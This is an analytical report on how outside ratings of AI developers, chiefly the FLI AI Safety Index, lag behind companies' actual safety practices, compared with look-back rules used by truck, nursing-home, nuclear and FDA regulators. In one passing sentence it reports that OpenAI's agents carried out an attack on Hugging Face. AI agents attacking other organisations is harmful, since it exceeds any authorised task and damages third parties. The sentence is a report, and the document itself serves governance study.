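At the last stage, people ask whether the changes are real or only "window dressing". Pfarrer and colleagues test this by asking whether what the organisation does internally matches what it tells outsiders. After a racial discrimination scandal in the 1990s, the oil company Texaco dismissed one executive, suspended another and took retirement benefits from two more. It also set up a committee to review its diversity programmes, and its chief executive took care that its public actions showed the same commitment. An organisation can fail the test by announcing changes it never makes (decoupling) or by making changes without telling anyone.

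Pfarrer and colleagues offer the model as advice to organisations, and they support it with earlier research and examples but do not test it as a whole. Its advice to admit fault is debatable, since the job candidate in Kim and colleagues' experiment who apologised for cheating did worse than the one who denied it. Moore and colleagues tested one form of rehabilitation, replacing the chief executive before announcing misconduct, and found that it protected a company only if the replacement came from outside.

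The model also describes how an organisation regains acceptance, which is different from becoming safe. Pfarrer and colleagues say that a small group of powerful stakeholders can be enough to settle each question. A developer could therefore satisfy its investors and the press at all four stages without changing how its engineers work. In particular, a critic can learn almost nothing about a developer's current practice from the fact that it was punished.

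The model is more useful for explaining why a critic hasn't changed her mind. Larkfield had restored full review by the end of 2026, but it has never confirmed its former engineer's account, explained the cutback or announced the repair. Its staff have done most of the fourth stage's work while its critics still have no answer to the first question. A critic who repeats the accusation in March 2027 is wrong about how Larkfield now reviews its code, but Larkfield has given her no evidence to justify a different opinion. If Larkfield published the dates when it cut and restored the reviews and let an outsider check them against its records, she would have much less excuse for repeating the accusation.

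## Have assessments of AI developers kept up with their practices?

Assessors of AI developers have usually caught up with published changes within a few months, but they miss some and can say little about what companies do in private. The best evidence is the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, whose reviewers have graded several of the same companies four times since December 2024. It can't be used to calculate an average lag, because outsiders have no separate record of what the companies did and when. But a few changes have known dates, which can be compared with when graders and reporters took account of them.

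### How the institute arrives at a grade

The Future of Life Institute divides safety into six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (preparation for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities), governance and accountability, and information sharing. For each domain, its staff write a grading sheet that lists what they found about each company under each indicator. For the July 2026 edition, they also emailed the companies 35 questions about topics such as whistleblowing, outside testing and internal use of models.

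The reviewers then give each company a single letter grade for the whole domain. The sheets describe roughly what each letter means. In governance, for instance, an A requires clear, enforceable accountability at every level, while an F means a company has no credible accountability. The institute converts the letters to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F, and averages the reviewers' grades in each domain. A company's overall score is the average of its six domain scores.

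This design makes it hard to find out why a grade changed. Reviewers don't grade the indicators separately, they choose their own weights, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential. If a company's grade for information sharing falls, an outsider can't tell whether the company stopped publishing something, ignored the survey or was graded by a stricter reviewer. The domains also count equally toward the overall score, although governance has four indicators and information sharing has ten. If a reviewer weighted the indicators equally within each domain, a governance indicator would affect the overall score two and a half times as much as an information-sharing one.

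### Four rounds of grades

The scores below come from the Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024), its *AI Safety Index Summer 2025* (2025), its *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) and the July 2026 edition. A dash means the edition didn't cover the company.

| Company | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C (2.13) | C+ (2.64) | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) |
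| OpenAI | D+ (1.32) | C (2.10) | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | D+ (1.55) | C- (1.76) | C (2.08) | C (2.01) |
| Meta | F (0.65) | D (1.06) | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | D (1.11) | F (0.62) | D (1.12) | D- (0.88) |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | – | D- (0.98) | D- (0.87) |
| xAI | D- (0.75) | D (1.23) | D (1.17) | F (0.65) |
| DeepSeek | – | F (0.37) | D (1.02) | F (0.47) |
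| Mistral | – | – | – | F (0.33) |

Most companies appeared to improve during 2025 and then slip a little, but the Future of Life Institute was changing its index at the same time. The July 2025 edition used 34 indicators, eight fewer than the previous edition, according to the institute's two-page summary.

| Edition | Companies | Indicators | Reviewers | Evidence cut-off | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
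| December 2024 | 6 | 42 | 7 | 27 November 2024 | 11 December 2024 |
| July 2025 | 7 | 34 | 6 | Scoring ended in early July | 17 July 2025 |
| December 2025 | 8 | 35 | 8 | 8 November 2025 | 2 December 2025 |
| July 2026 | 9 | 37 | 7 | 3 June 2026 | 7 July 2026 |

OpenAI made the largest gain between the first two editions, from 1.32 to 2.10. It declined to take part in 2024, and the institute's penalty for not engaging with its survey was one step off the transparency grade (such as from D+ to D). A step is worth about 0.3 points in one of six domains, or 0.05 overall, so the penalty explains very little of OpenAI's 0.78 gain. The new indicators and reviewers could explain much more of it, and so could better practices, but it's impossible to tell from the scores alone how much each contributed.

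The last two editions are easier to compare because they share 35 indicators. Of the eight companies in both editions, seven scored lower in July 2026 and Meta scored higher.

### Grades that move when practice may not have

OpenAI's overall grade fell from C+ to C in July 2026 because its score dropped by 0.03, just enough to take it below the 2.3 that a C+ requires. The institute's report lists the grade as C in the scorecard but C+ in the text. A reader who saw only the letters might think OpenAI had become noticeably less safe than Anthropic, whose score fell by 0.01 and whose grade didn't change.

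Ranks can mislead even more. The Future of Life Institute lists Meta's rise from sixth place to fourth among its main findings. Meta's score did increase by 0.22, but Meta would have come fourth even if its score had stayed at 1.10, because xAI and Z.ai, which had been just ahead of it, both fell below that level. In December 2025, Meta in sixth place was only 0.07 points behind xAI in fourth.

Changes in the review panel can also affect scores. Between the last two editions, two reviewers left, one joined and six stayed. Replacing one of seven reviewers with someone who grades every company a full letter higher would raise every score by about 0.14. The scores of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Alibaba Cloud each moved less than that between those editions, so their small declines are weak evidence that anything changed at the companies. xAI's fall of 0.52 is harder to explain this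 way, since a stricter panel would normally have marked Meta down as well.

xAI answered the institute's survey in late 2025 but not in 2026, while Meta did the reverse. Over the same period, Meta's grade for information sharing rose from D- to D+, and xAI's fell from C to D. Taking part in the survey is one of the ten indicators in that domain, and the institute also uses the answers as evidence in other domains. For example, Meta gave the institute details of its whistleblowing policy, which then scored an average of 4.7 out of 10, not far behind Anthropic's 5.7. Meta's code of conduct refers to a complaint policy that the public can't access, so some of the apparent progress may have come from Meta telling the institute about an older policy.

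DeepSeek's scores are the hardest to believe as a record of practice. They nearly tripled between July and December 2025, then fell by more than half. In December 2025 the institute credited DeepSeek with more outspoken employees and with contributions to safety standards, but the company had published no safety framework then and still had none in July 2026. I suspect most of the change in scores came from how reviewers interpreted a small amount of evidence. Reviewers disagreed similarly in July 2026 about companies with no reported whistleblowing incidents. Some found little to evaluate, while others gave weight to the absence of reported retaliation.

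### Topics that drop out of the index

Assessors can also miss a change because they have stopped checking for it. The first edition of the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index had an indicator for military and intelligence uses of AI. The December 2025 edition had none, and the institute added a new one, "Military Use of AI", in July 2026. According to the institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all gradually reversed their earlier bans on military applications between 2024 and 2026. Reviewers in December 2025 could still have considered military use, but the grading sheets had no separate section for it.

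The institute handled promises to pause development in a similar way. In 2024 the safety-framework domain had eight indicators, including one for "conditional pauses" and another for adherence to the framework. Later editions have four broader indicators, which cover how a company identifies risks, analyses them, treats them and governs the process. These cover more of what a framework should contain, but a company can now improve its grade by writing a more thorough framework while weakening its promise to pause. Anthropic appears to have done this in 2026.

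New indicators can also hide improvement. In July 2026 the current-harms domain included serious incidents for the first time. Meta's grade there fell from D+ to D-, and one reviewer mentioned a jury finding of $375 million over children's safety. The lower grade partly offset Meta's gains in four other domains, so its overall score poorly reflects what it had changed since the last edition.

### How old the evidence is

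The evidence in a new edition of the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index is already a few weeks old at publication, and the gap has grown. The December 2024 edition appeared 14 days after its evidence cut-off, the December 2025 edition 24 days after, and the July 2026 edition 34 days after. Companies also keep making changes while the reviewers work. *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) warned that its scores didn't reflect the release of xAI's Grok 4 or OpenAI's commitment to sign the European Union's code of practice, because both came too late for the scoring.

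The wait between editions adds a longer delay. A company that published a reform on 9 November 2025, the day after one cut-off, had to wait 240 days for the July 2026 grades to reflect it, while one that did so on 3 June 2026 waited 34 days. If changes were spread evenly between the two dates, the average wait would be about 137 days. These figures assume that evidence is public immediately and that reviewers act on it at the first opportunity.

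For the index's information on AI safety research, the Future of Life Institute uses AILabWatch, a website that tracks the work of AI developers. Zach Stein-Perlman last updated the site on 15 September 2025, 261 days before the cut-off. The institute's staff added more recent research and companies that the site didn't cover, so reviewers didn't have to rely on the old list, but readers who followed the link to the site would still find it.

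The report that accompanies the grades can make them seem newer than they are. Its introduction covers several events after the grading sheets closed, including a document that OpenAI published on 26 June about its GPT-5.6 Sol model. Reviewers received the sheets on 3 June, so the grades may not reflect those events.

eWEEK's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) was still reporting the grades on 9 August, 67 days after the cut-off. By then, OpenAI's agents had carried out the July attack on the AI company Hugging Face. eWEEK does warn that the scores don't certify how safely individual models perform.

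Reviewers had graded documents about Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, but by the autumn the companies had also replaced those models. In the newsletter *AI #197*, thezvi describes GPT 6.2 Astra as the latest frontier model and mentions using Claude Opus 5.5. The newsletter also reports that OpenAI has agreed to some form of embedded evaluators (outsiders who assess safety from inside the company), and that Anthropic's chief executive has described steps the company took on its own. The grades can't reflect these changes until the next edition, and the Future of Life Institute's website still lists the summer 2026 edition, with no winter edition yet. Anyone relying on those grades in December 2026 is using evidence about six months old.

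### Transparency scores and framework scores

Other organisations also score AI developers, but their results don't provide a simple check on the safety index. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, from Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models, grades companies on how much they disclose about their models and how they build them. The 2025 edition raised the standard for disclosures, added indicators on new topics and covered more of the companies' own practices. A company that disclosed exactly as much as in 2024 could therefore have scored lower.

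Companies also participated less in the 2025 edition. Stanford CRFM's researchers had to collect the information themselves for six companies, including Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek, using an AI agent to help find anything they had overlooked. A company that declines to write its own report may lose points for information the researchers missed, and outside readers can't tell whether the researchers missed it or the company kept it secret.

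The two indexes haven't always been independent either. The Future of Life Institute used the May 2024 transparency scores as one of its indicators in December 2024, so a developer's poor marks in both partly reflected the same assessment.

A December 2025 study by Stelling and colleagues covered a narrower subject in more detail, scoring twelve safety frameworks on 65 criteria. Applying the same criteria to each new version of a framework would be a good way to show what had changed in the text, but it would not show whether staff follow it. The scores also go out of date when a company replaces its framework, as Anthropic did in February 2026, about two months after the study came out. The study's score for Anthropic therefore applies to a policy that the company has withdrawn.

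SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies how AI companies manage risk, updated its ranking of safety frameworks in July 2026. The Future of Life Institute took its four framework indicators from SaferAI and also received the evidence behind SaferAI's assessments, but its own reviewers assigned the grades. Agreement between SaferAI's ranking and the institute's framework grades is therefore weaker confirmation than agreement between two fully independent assessments would be.

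### What the polls can and can't show

It is harder to tell how up to date the public's view of AI companies is, because few polls cover the safety of particular developers. The Axios Harris poll ranks well-known companies by their general reputation among Americans. OpenAI came 68th in both 2024 and 2026, and Anthropic came 15th in 2026.

Over roughly the same period, OpenAI's score in the safety index rose from 1.32 to 2.28. A company's general reputation depends on more than safety, so this doesn't show that the public failed to notice an improvement. People may admire a company because its chatbot is useful, or dislike it because they fear for their jobs. A rank also depends on how the other companies on the list are doing, so OpenAI could have gained or lost a good deal of public trust and still come 68th. Part of OpenAI's higher score may also be due to changes in the index rather than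 in the company's practices.

Anthropic finished far ahead of OpenAI in the poll and also leads the safety index, but this may be a coincidence. To measure assessment lag, pollsters would have to ask similar people repeatedly how carefully each company handles safety.

### Four changes and when others took account of them

Four changes since 2024 show how the delay in assessment can vary. Two were at least partly improvements, and two were declines. xAI's fall in the index has no single cause, so the table uses the company's loss of its status as a benefit corporation, a legal form that commits a company to a public benefit as well as profit.

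| Change | When it happened | When the press reported it | When the safety index took account of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI withdrew its non-disparagement terms | May 2024 | May 2024 | Missing from the July 2026 entry on its record |
| Meta revised its safety framework | Probably between November 2025 and June 2026 | By 7 July 2026, as part of its rise in rank | 7 July 2026 |
| xAI gave up benefit-corporation status | Before May 2025 | August 2025 | December 2025 at the earliest |
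| Anthropic weakened its pledge to pause | 24 February 2026 | February 2026 | 7 July 2026 |

The table has no column for public reaction because no poll measured how people responded to any individual change. The press dates mark only when a report first appeared, not when most readers had heard of it.

### OpenAI's agreements with departing staff

OpenAI used to ask departing employees to sign agreements that barred them from criticising the company and put their equity at risk if they did. It withdrew those terms in May 2024. The Future of Life Institute had begun collecting evidence for its first index on 14 May, so the dispute was in the news while its staff were doing that work. The index had an indicator for whistleblower protection and non-disparagement agreements.

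Two years later, the Future of Life Institute gave its reviewers an account of the dispute that didn't mention that OpenAI had withdrawn the non-disparagement and equity terms. The July 2026 sheet repeats a summary used in the July 2025 and December 2025 editions. It mentions resignations over safety, public disputes about the terms, and a June 2024 campaign for a "right to warn". The entry for Anthropic does record that the company publicly renounced non-disparagement clauses in July 2024.

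Like the reporter's background sentence about Larkfield, the summary of OpenAI's dispute is accurate but gives a reader no reason to suspect anything is missing. A careful reviewer could, however, have connected it with evidence of OpenAI's current rules elsewhere in the same sheets. The institute scored each company's whistleblowing policy on whether it states explicitly that confidentiality and non-disparagement agreements can't prevent staff from reporting safety concerns. OpenAI's policy of January 2026 got 7 out of 10, compared with 9 each for Anthropic and Google and 0 for Meta.

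OpenAI's critics might reply that withdrawing the terms ended one threat without changing the culture behind it. They could cite the company's firing in January 2026 of an executive who had opposed a planned erotica feature in ChatGPT. OpenAI gave sexual discrimination as its reason. If that is true, the firing has little to do with safety culture, and the evidence reviewed here isn't enough to settle the matter.

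To reward reforms, the institute tells reviewers to give evidence from the past 24 months twice the weight of older evidence. In this case the rule works against a reform. The cut-off was 3 June 2026, so the 24-month window began on 3 June 2024, days or weeks after OpenAI's withdrawal but probably before the campaign that followed it.

The omission doesn't explain the latest fall in OpenAI's governance grade, from C+ to C, because the December 2025 edition used the same account. It may have made the grade too low in both editions, but the reviewers' individual reasons are confidential.

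### Meta's revised framework

Meta had pledged at a summit in Seoul to write a safety framework, but in December 2024 it had none, and the reviewers gave it an F in that domain. By December 2025 it had published a framework and received a D+. The revised version, called the Advanced AI Scaling Framework, raised its grade to a C- in July 2026.

The Future of Life Institute lists the more detailed framework as recent progress, which suggests that Meta published it after the previous cut-off. If so, the index took between 34 and 240 days to reflect the revision. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported Meta's rise in the ranking the day the index came out.

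In its new framework, Meta commits to publishing a specification of how it wants its most advanced models to behave. It also told the institute that it was developing a way for employees to confidentially report breaches of the framework. Neither was in place at the cut-off, so the better grade did not show that Meta's staff were already doing these things.

The reviewers praised the framework's account of how Meta's models might cause harm, but criticised its treatment of chemical and biological risks and said the board had no power over decisions to release a model. In December 2025 the institute had credited Meta with "clear thresholds" for dangerous capabilities, but in July 2026 the reviewers complained that Meta did not disclose its thresholds. They also thought Meta had retreated from its earlier commitment to pause. The C- therefore averages parts that improved and parts that seem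 to have got worse, so no single lag applies to it.

### xAI's fall

xAI's score rose from 0.75 in December 2024 to 1.23 in July 2025, when at least one decline had already happened without the public knowing. The company told a court in May 2025 that it was a Nevada benefit corporation, although it had by then given up that status. The news came out in August, a month after the July edition. Whatever the reviewers knew about xAI's legal structure that summer, they couldn't have learned of the change from those reports.

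xAI's later fall came from several domains. Between December 2025 and July 2026 its governance grade went from D to F, and its grades for information sharing, risk assessment and safety frameworks fell too. The Future of Life Institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team, and said that nothing in xAI's framework connected the crossing of a risk threshold to a decision about release.

xAI didn't answer the 2026 survey, so the institute scored its whistleblowing policy using the company's answers from late 2025. In those answers, xAI named the role responsible for overseeing reports and promised protection against retaliation. The policy scored 1.0 out of 10, but the evidence for that score was more than six months old, and xAI could have replaced it by replying.

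Outsiders can see whether xAI publishes the system prompts (standing instructions) for its chatbot, Grok. In February and May 2025, unauthorised changes to Grok's system prompt caused it to censor political content and then make racially charged statements. xAI responded by publishing the prompts and promising to keep them up to date. The July 2026 sheet says that the company "regularly releases" them, but gives the date of the last update as December 2025. The prompts may not have changed since then. If they had, reviewers were reading about a practice that had stopped about half a year earlier, and the date of the last update should have made them doubt the description.

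The reviewers criticised xAI over reports that people had used Grok to produce sexual images of children and to undress people in photographs. The company's grade for current harms stayed the same because it was already an F in December 2025 and could not fall further.

*AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) attributed the low current-harms scores of December 2025 partly to "horrific incidents" involving ChatGPT. OpenAI's grade in that domain then rose from C- to C in July 2026, even though the institute had just added an indicator for serious incidents and reviewers still mentioned a lawsuit over a user's death. OpenAI may have improved its safeguards, or the incidents may have made less of an impression on reviewers the second time.

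### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which the company says took effect on 24 February 2026, replaced that promise with a commitment to consider a pause, depending partly on what competitors do. The news site Semafor reported the change the same month.

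The safety index reflected the change 133 days later, on 7 July. That is close to the average wait implied by the two cut-offs. The delay came from the index's timetable, since the change had been public for 99 days before the evidence cut-off. On 7 July, Axios led its story with the finding that leading companies had weakened their pledges. Readers who hadn't followed the coverage in February could easily have thought the four-month-old change was new.

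The reviewers disliked Anthropic's retreat. One told the Future of Life Institute that the retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", and the institute urged Anthropic to reverse it. Yet Anthropic's framework grade rose from C+ to B-. The reviewers considered its framework the most detailed of the nine companies' and credited it with outside checks on whether the company follows its procedures and outside reviews of its risk reports.

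Its supporters could argue that this is a fair exchange, because a developer that stops alone may let less careful rivals take the lead. Anthropic has since endorsed the option of a slowdown or pause, but only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stop together on verifiable terms. Critics on the panel answer that if every developer waits for the others, none will stop, and that such conditions encourage a race to the bottom.

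The same reviewers said that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened their pledges. Between December 2025 and July 2026, OpenAI's framework grade stayed at C+, Google DeepMind's fell from C+ to C, and Meta's rose from D+ to C-. A reader could not have told from the framework grades alone that all four companies had moved in the same direction on pausing.

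## How much of the past should a safety rating count?

Anyone who rates safety must decide how far back to count incidents and inspection results (the *look-back period*) and how much less weight to give older ones. The Future of Life Institute, for example, gives recent evidence double weight. A rating with a short look-back period soon reflects a change in practice, but it rests on few events, so luck affects it more and a company can prepare for it more easily. A longer period makes the rating steadier but slower to reflect such changes.

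### Eight incidents each

Suppose two AI developers each had eight incidents of similar seriousness over four years. From the oldest year to the newest, the first had 4, 3, 1 and 0, and the second had 0, 1, 3 and 4. The first seems to be improving and the second getting worse, but a rating based only on the total would treat them the same.

One remedy is to halve an incident's weight for each year of its age, so an incident from the newest year counts as 1, and incidents from the three years before count as 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The first developer then scores 0 + 0.5 + 0.75 + 0.5 = 1.75, and the second scores 4 + 1.5 + 0.25 + 0 = 5.75.

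| Rule | First developer | Second developer | Average age of the evidence | Typical random error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total for the past year | 0 | 4 | 0.5 years | 71% |
| Four years, halving each year | 1.75 | 5.75 | 1.2 years | 43% |
| Total for four years | 8 | 8 | 2 years | 35% |

The last column shows how much a score would typically vary by chance if a developer's practices never changed and incidents happened at random, twice a year on average. Under the one-year rule, such a developer would have no incidents in about 14% of years and four or more in another 14%. More than a quarter of its ratings would therefore make it look either faultless or at least twice as bad as it is.

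The one-year rule is also the easiest to game. A developer bidding for a government contract could take great care for twelve months and then stop, or delay news of an incident until after the rating was published. But a longer look-back period, such as four years, lets a company cut its safety work after three clean years and still keep a respectable total for some time.

A fixed cut-off also causes sudden jumps. If the first developer goes another year without an incident, its four oldest drop out of the plain total together, and its score falls from eight to four without any action by the company that day. Under the halving rule, those four incidents were contributing only half a point in total.

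### One severe incident

These sums don't account for the severity of incidents. Suppose a rater decides that a severe incident, such as the theft of a model's weights, counts as much as 20 ordinary ones. A developer that has one ordinary incident every year normally scores about 1.9 under the halving rule. In the year of a theft, its score jumps to 21.9. It then falls to 11.9, 6.9 and 4.4 over the next three years, and returns to 1.9 in the fourth.

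The score falls at the same pace whether or not the developer fixed the weakness, because it depends on the incident's age and not on whether the cause remains. If the developer fixed the weakness within a month, its score therefore stays too high for years.

Counting a theft as 20 incidents is a guess, and the ranking can depend on it. Two years after the theft, this developer scores 6.9, worse than the declining developer's 5.75 in the first example. If the rater had counted a theft as ten incidents, this developer would score 4.4, better than the declining one. A long look-back period doesn't solve the problem either, since most careless developers will have no theft on record even over four years, and years without a theft are weak evidence of safety.

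### Informing an audience and motivating a company

Many raters want both to inform an audience and to push companies to improve, and the two aims can call for different weights on past performance. In *Motivational Ratings*, Hörner and Lambert (2021) studied this conflict in a mathematical model of a worker and a rater. The worker has a reason to try hard now because good results will improve her later ratings. Hörner and Lambert worked out which way of rating her would make her try hardest.

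The most informative rating for an employer is the best estimate of the worker's ability. If ability changes slowly, old results remain useful, so the rater should adjust the estimate only a little after each new result. But then the worker gains little from extra effort this year.

An AI developer could face the same incentive. Suppose extra spending on safety raises its test results by ten points for one year. If its rating moves a fifth of the way toward each new result, the rating is 2 points higher in the first year, 1.6 in the second and 1.28 in the third. If it moves three fifths of the way, the rating is 6 points higher, then 2.4, then 0.96. The yearly gains eventually add up to ten points in both cases, so managers who can wait have no reason to prefer either rating. Managers who care only about next year's funding round would count a gain of 2 points under the slower rating and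 6 under the faster one.

A single lucky or unlucky year also moves the faster rating three times as far as the slower one. Customers who know this will respond less strongly to each point. If they respond only a third as strongly, the faster rating gives the managers no more reason to spend than the slower one.

The most motivating rating is a weighted sum of the worker's past results and has two parts. In the earlier version of the paper, Hörner and Lambert explain that one part reflects what the rater believes about the worker and the other reflects the worker's preferences. For a developer, those preferences would include how soon its managers want a reward. A rater could update each part from its last value and the newest evidence, as in the partial-adjustment formula. She can't update the total this way, so she has to keep more than last year's published score.

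In the model, working harder may also lower some of the worker's later ratings. If the rating is a weighted sum, this can happen only when some old results count negatively, so that good work raises the standard for later years. An AI developer would probably call that unfair, and its customers would struggle to interpret the rating. Hörner and Lambert's formula is therefore less useful to a safety index than their general finding that the most accurate rating may not be the most motivating one.

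A rating's effect on effort also depends on how finely it distinguishes between results. *Optimal Rating Design under Moral Hazard* (2020) considers work such as maintenance, where more effort makes the outcome more predictable. A rater encourages effort in such work by reporting bad results in full and grouping the good ones together. In innovation, where more effort makes the outcome riskier, grouping the bad results together protects people who try something new and fail.

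Much of a developer's safety work, such as securing its computers and reviewing code, resembles maintenance, while research into new safeguards is closer to innovation. By this reasoning, a rater should distinguish carefully between a poor security record and a terrible one, but shouldn't punish a failed safety experiment in the same way.

### Ratings that fade with time

The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), which regulates American truck and bus companies, weights violations by age when deciding which companies to investigate. Its *Safety Measurement System (SMS) Methodology* (2026) assigns a severity from 1 to 10 to each violation that police or other inspectors find at the roadside. FMCSA multiplies the severity by 3 for the first six months, by 2 for the next six and by 1 for the following year, then stops counting the violation. A violation with a severity of 8 therefore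 adds 24 points at first, then 16, then 8.

A company can improve its score faster in some categories than in others. FMCSA scores breaches of the limits on drivers' hours by dividing the weighted violations by the weighted number of inspections, including clean ones. Suppose three inspections 14 months ago, each with a weight of 1, each found a violation with a severity of 6. The company's score is 18 ÷ 3, or 6. If it then passes three inspections within six months, each has a weight of 3, so the divisor rises by 9 and the score falls to 18 ÷ 12, or 1.5. For unsafe driving, FMCSA divides by the size of the fleet, adjusted for mileage, so clean inspections don't lower the score and the company mostly has to wait for its old violations to count for less.

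FMCSA ranks each company against others with a similar number of inspections, violations or crashes, because scores based on a few events vary more. A company needs at least three relevant inspections to be ranked on drivers' hours, and at least two crashes to be ranked on crashes. It also drops out of the unsafe-driving ranking once all its violations are more than 12 months old. But one new violation can bring it back, and the old ones then count again until they reach 24 months.

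If investigators find a violation so severe that the company must correct it immediately, FMCSA flags the company for 12 months, whatever its score.

In 2014 FMCSA tested the system by calculating scores from old data and counting crashes over the following 18 months. Companies that the system would have flagged in at least one category had a 79% higher crash rate than active companies with no flags. This is good evidence that the scores identify riskier companies, though it doesn't show that weights of 3, 2 and 1 work better than others.

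Sparse data are a problem even for trucks. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reported that high-risk companies were difficult to identify and recommended that decisions about a company's fitness to operate account for the limits of the available information.

The best weights also depend on the agency's goal. The National Academies' *Improving Motor Carrier Safety Measurement* (2017) explains that an agency that wants to predict crashes should give more weight to a company's crash record. An agency that wants to prevent crashes could give that record less weight and count a wider range of violations that reveal careless management, even if those violations don't predict crashes. Anyone who rates AI developers for both customers and regulators faces the same choice.

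Very precise severity weights may not be worth the trouble. According to FMCSA's *Approved Changes to SMS Methodology*, the agency compared several approaches and decided that customising the weight of every violation mattered less than recording that the violation had occurred. It plans to replace the ten-point scale with weights of 1 and 2, although the June 2026 manual still uses the old scale. A November 2024 notice also lists a greater focus on recent violations among the changes.

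Ratings of American nursing homes use a different kind of look-back period. The *Five-Star Quality Rating System*, from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), describes ratings of one to five stars, with separate ratings for inspections, staffing and measures of residents' care. The inspection rating used to count the three latest inspection cycles, with the newest making up half the score, the one before it a third and the oldest a sixth.

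A cycle was supposed to last no more than 15 months, so no regular inspection in the rating should have been more than 45 months old. But three cycles cover a longer period when inspectors fall behind. If each took 24 months, they would cover six years. In a 2025 memo, CMS cited a backlog when it announced that it would drop the oldest cycle.

Even a small weight on old evidence can matter if the old result was bad enough. Suppose a home received 120 penalty points at its oldest inspection and 30 at each of the next two. Under the three-cycle rule, its score is 15 + 10 + 20 = 45. The oldest inspection contributes 20 of those points, despite having a weight of only one sixth. Once CMS drops that inspection, the score falls to 30, although the home hasn't changed.

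Families seem to use the stars. Werner, Konetzka and Polsky (2016) found that after CMS introduced them, one-star homes typically lost about 8% of their market share and five-star homes gained about 6%. A home that has improved can therefore lose residents while its old inspections still count.

Nursing homes also have a reason to improve their figures without improving their care. CMS found that some homes had wrongly recorded residents as having schizophrenia, a diagnosis that exempts a resident from CMS's measure of antipsychotic drug use. CMS now audits these records and adjusts the ratings of homes that got them wrong. A shorter look-back period would not have fixed this, because the new records were as misleading as the old ones.

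### Deleting old records

When an agency stops counting old events altogether, its audience may lose useful information. Credit bureaus in the United States must delete a bankruptcy from a person's file after ten years. *What Happens When Information Leaves a Market?* (Musto, 2004) studied people whose bankruptcies had passed that limit. When the record was deleted, their credit scores rose and banks lent them more, though their finances had not suddenly improved. They later defaulted more often than the full record would have predicted.

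So the bankruptcies were still informative after ten years. The law may still be justified, because people may deserve a fresh start even if lenders lose some money. That argument is weaker for a company that makes a dangerous product, because the missing information would put its customers and neighbours at risk.

Deleting a record because it is wrong is different from deleting it because it is old. FMCSA removes a violation from a company's score if a court dismisses the ticket, and cuts its severity to 1 if the court convicts the driver of a different charge. The company or driver has to send in certified court documents. An AI developer that could show that an accusation was false would have similar grounds for getting it removed, however recent it was. A developer that had only repaired the fault would not, but it could reasonably ask the rater to note the repair beside the original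 record.

### Findings that stay open until someone checks

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) doesn't drop serious findings just because they are old. According to its *Operating Reactor Assessment Program* (2026), inspectors grade each problem at a power plant green, white, yellow or red, from least to most serious. Any finding worse than green normally counts against the plant until the operator passes a follow-up inspection of that problem. If the operator fails, the finding stays open and the inspectors return.

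Until May 2023, the NRC had to count a finding for at least four quarters. An operator that received a white finding in January and passed the follow-up inspection in June would still have had it counted until the end of the year. Now, once the NRC has issued its report and a letter confirming the change, the finding stops counting as of the day in June when the inspectors presented their results.

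The NRC also deals with problems that disappear from the figures without being fixed. Operators report safety indicators every quarter. Some of these indicators count recent events, so they can return to green merely because old events have dropped out of the count. When this happens, NRC staff open a substitute finding of the original colour, which counts until the plant passes the inspection.

White findings never add up to a red one, however many a plant has. They put the plant in the second of five columns, where it gets one extra type of inspection. A single red finding, or more than one yellow, puts it in the fourth column. The fifth is for plants that the NRC orders to shut down. Keeping the levels separate avoids having to decide whether a theft counts as much as ten ordinary incidents or 20.

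Minor problems still count when there are many of them. If inspectors trace at least 20 findings in a year to human performance, such as staff not following procedures, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission treats them as a possible sign of a wider weakness. For serious faults, it uses an inspection instead of a one-year count.

To leave the fourth column, a plant must close its findings and carry out a list of improvements agreed with the NRC, which warns that real improvement typically takes longer than several quarters. Its official assessment then returns to whichever column its current findings justify, but the NRC may continue extra inspections and meetings for up to two years.

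The NRC gives operators some credit for finding their own faults. Since May 2026, a white finding that the operator identified itself no longer moves a plant out of the best column. The NRC can also leave out an old design fault if it doesn't reflect a current weakness and the operator found it through a voluntary search, corrects it promptly and could not have been expected to find it through routine checks. Without such rules, an operator would get a worse assessment for looking harder for faults.

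It is hard to test whether all this makes plants safer. The NRC (2026) describes a self-assessment for 2025 that included a report on performance measures and a review of its routine inspections. A review by the agency's own staff is weaker evidence than FMCSA's comparison with later crashes, but serious nuclear accidents are too rare for such a comparison, and serious AI incidents may be too.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) closes cases in a similar way. When it finds serious violations at a food, drug or medical-device company, it may publish a warning letter. For letters issued since September 2009, it can later publish a close-out letter, but only after verifying, usually through another inspection, that the company has corrected the violations. The warning remains on the FDA's website with the close-out letter listed beside it. The close-out letter covers only the violations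 in the warning letter, so it doesn't certify that the company is safe in general.

| Scheme | Look-back period | Weights | How an old finding stops counting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nursing-home inspections (CMS) | Two inspection cycles, formerly three | Newer inspections count more | Newer inspections replace it |
| Truck and bus companies (FMCSA) | 24 months | 3, 2 or 1 by age, times a severity of 1 to 10 | Time passes, though clean inspections dilute it in some categories |
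| Nuclear plants (NRC) | No fixed limit for serious findings, one year for patterns of minor ones | Four colours, with no reduction for age | The plant passes a follow-up inspection |
| Warning letters (FDA) | No fixed limit | None | The FDA verifies the corrections |

### When nobody comes back to inspect

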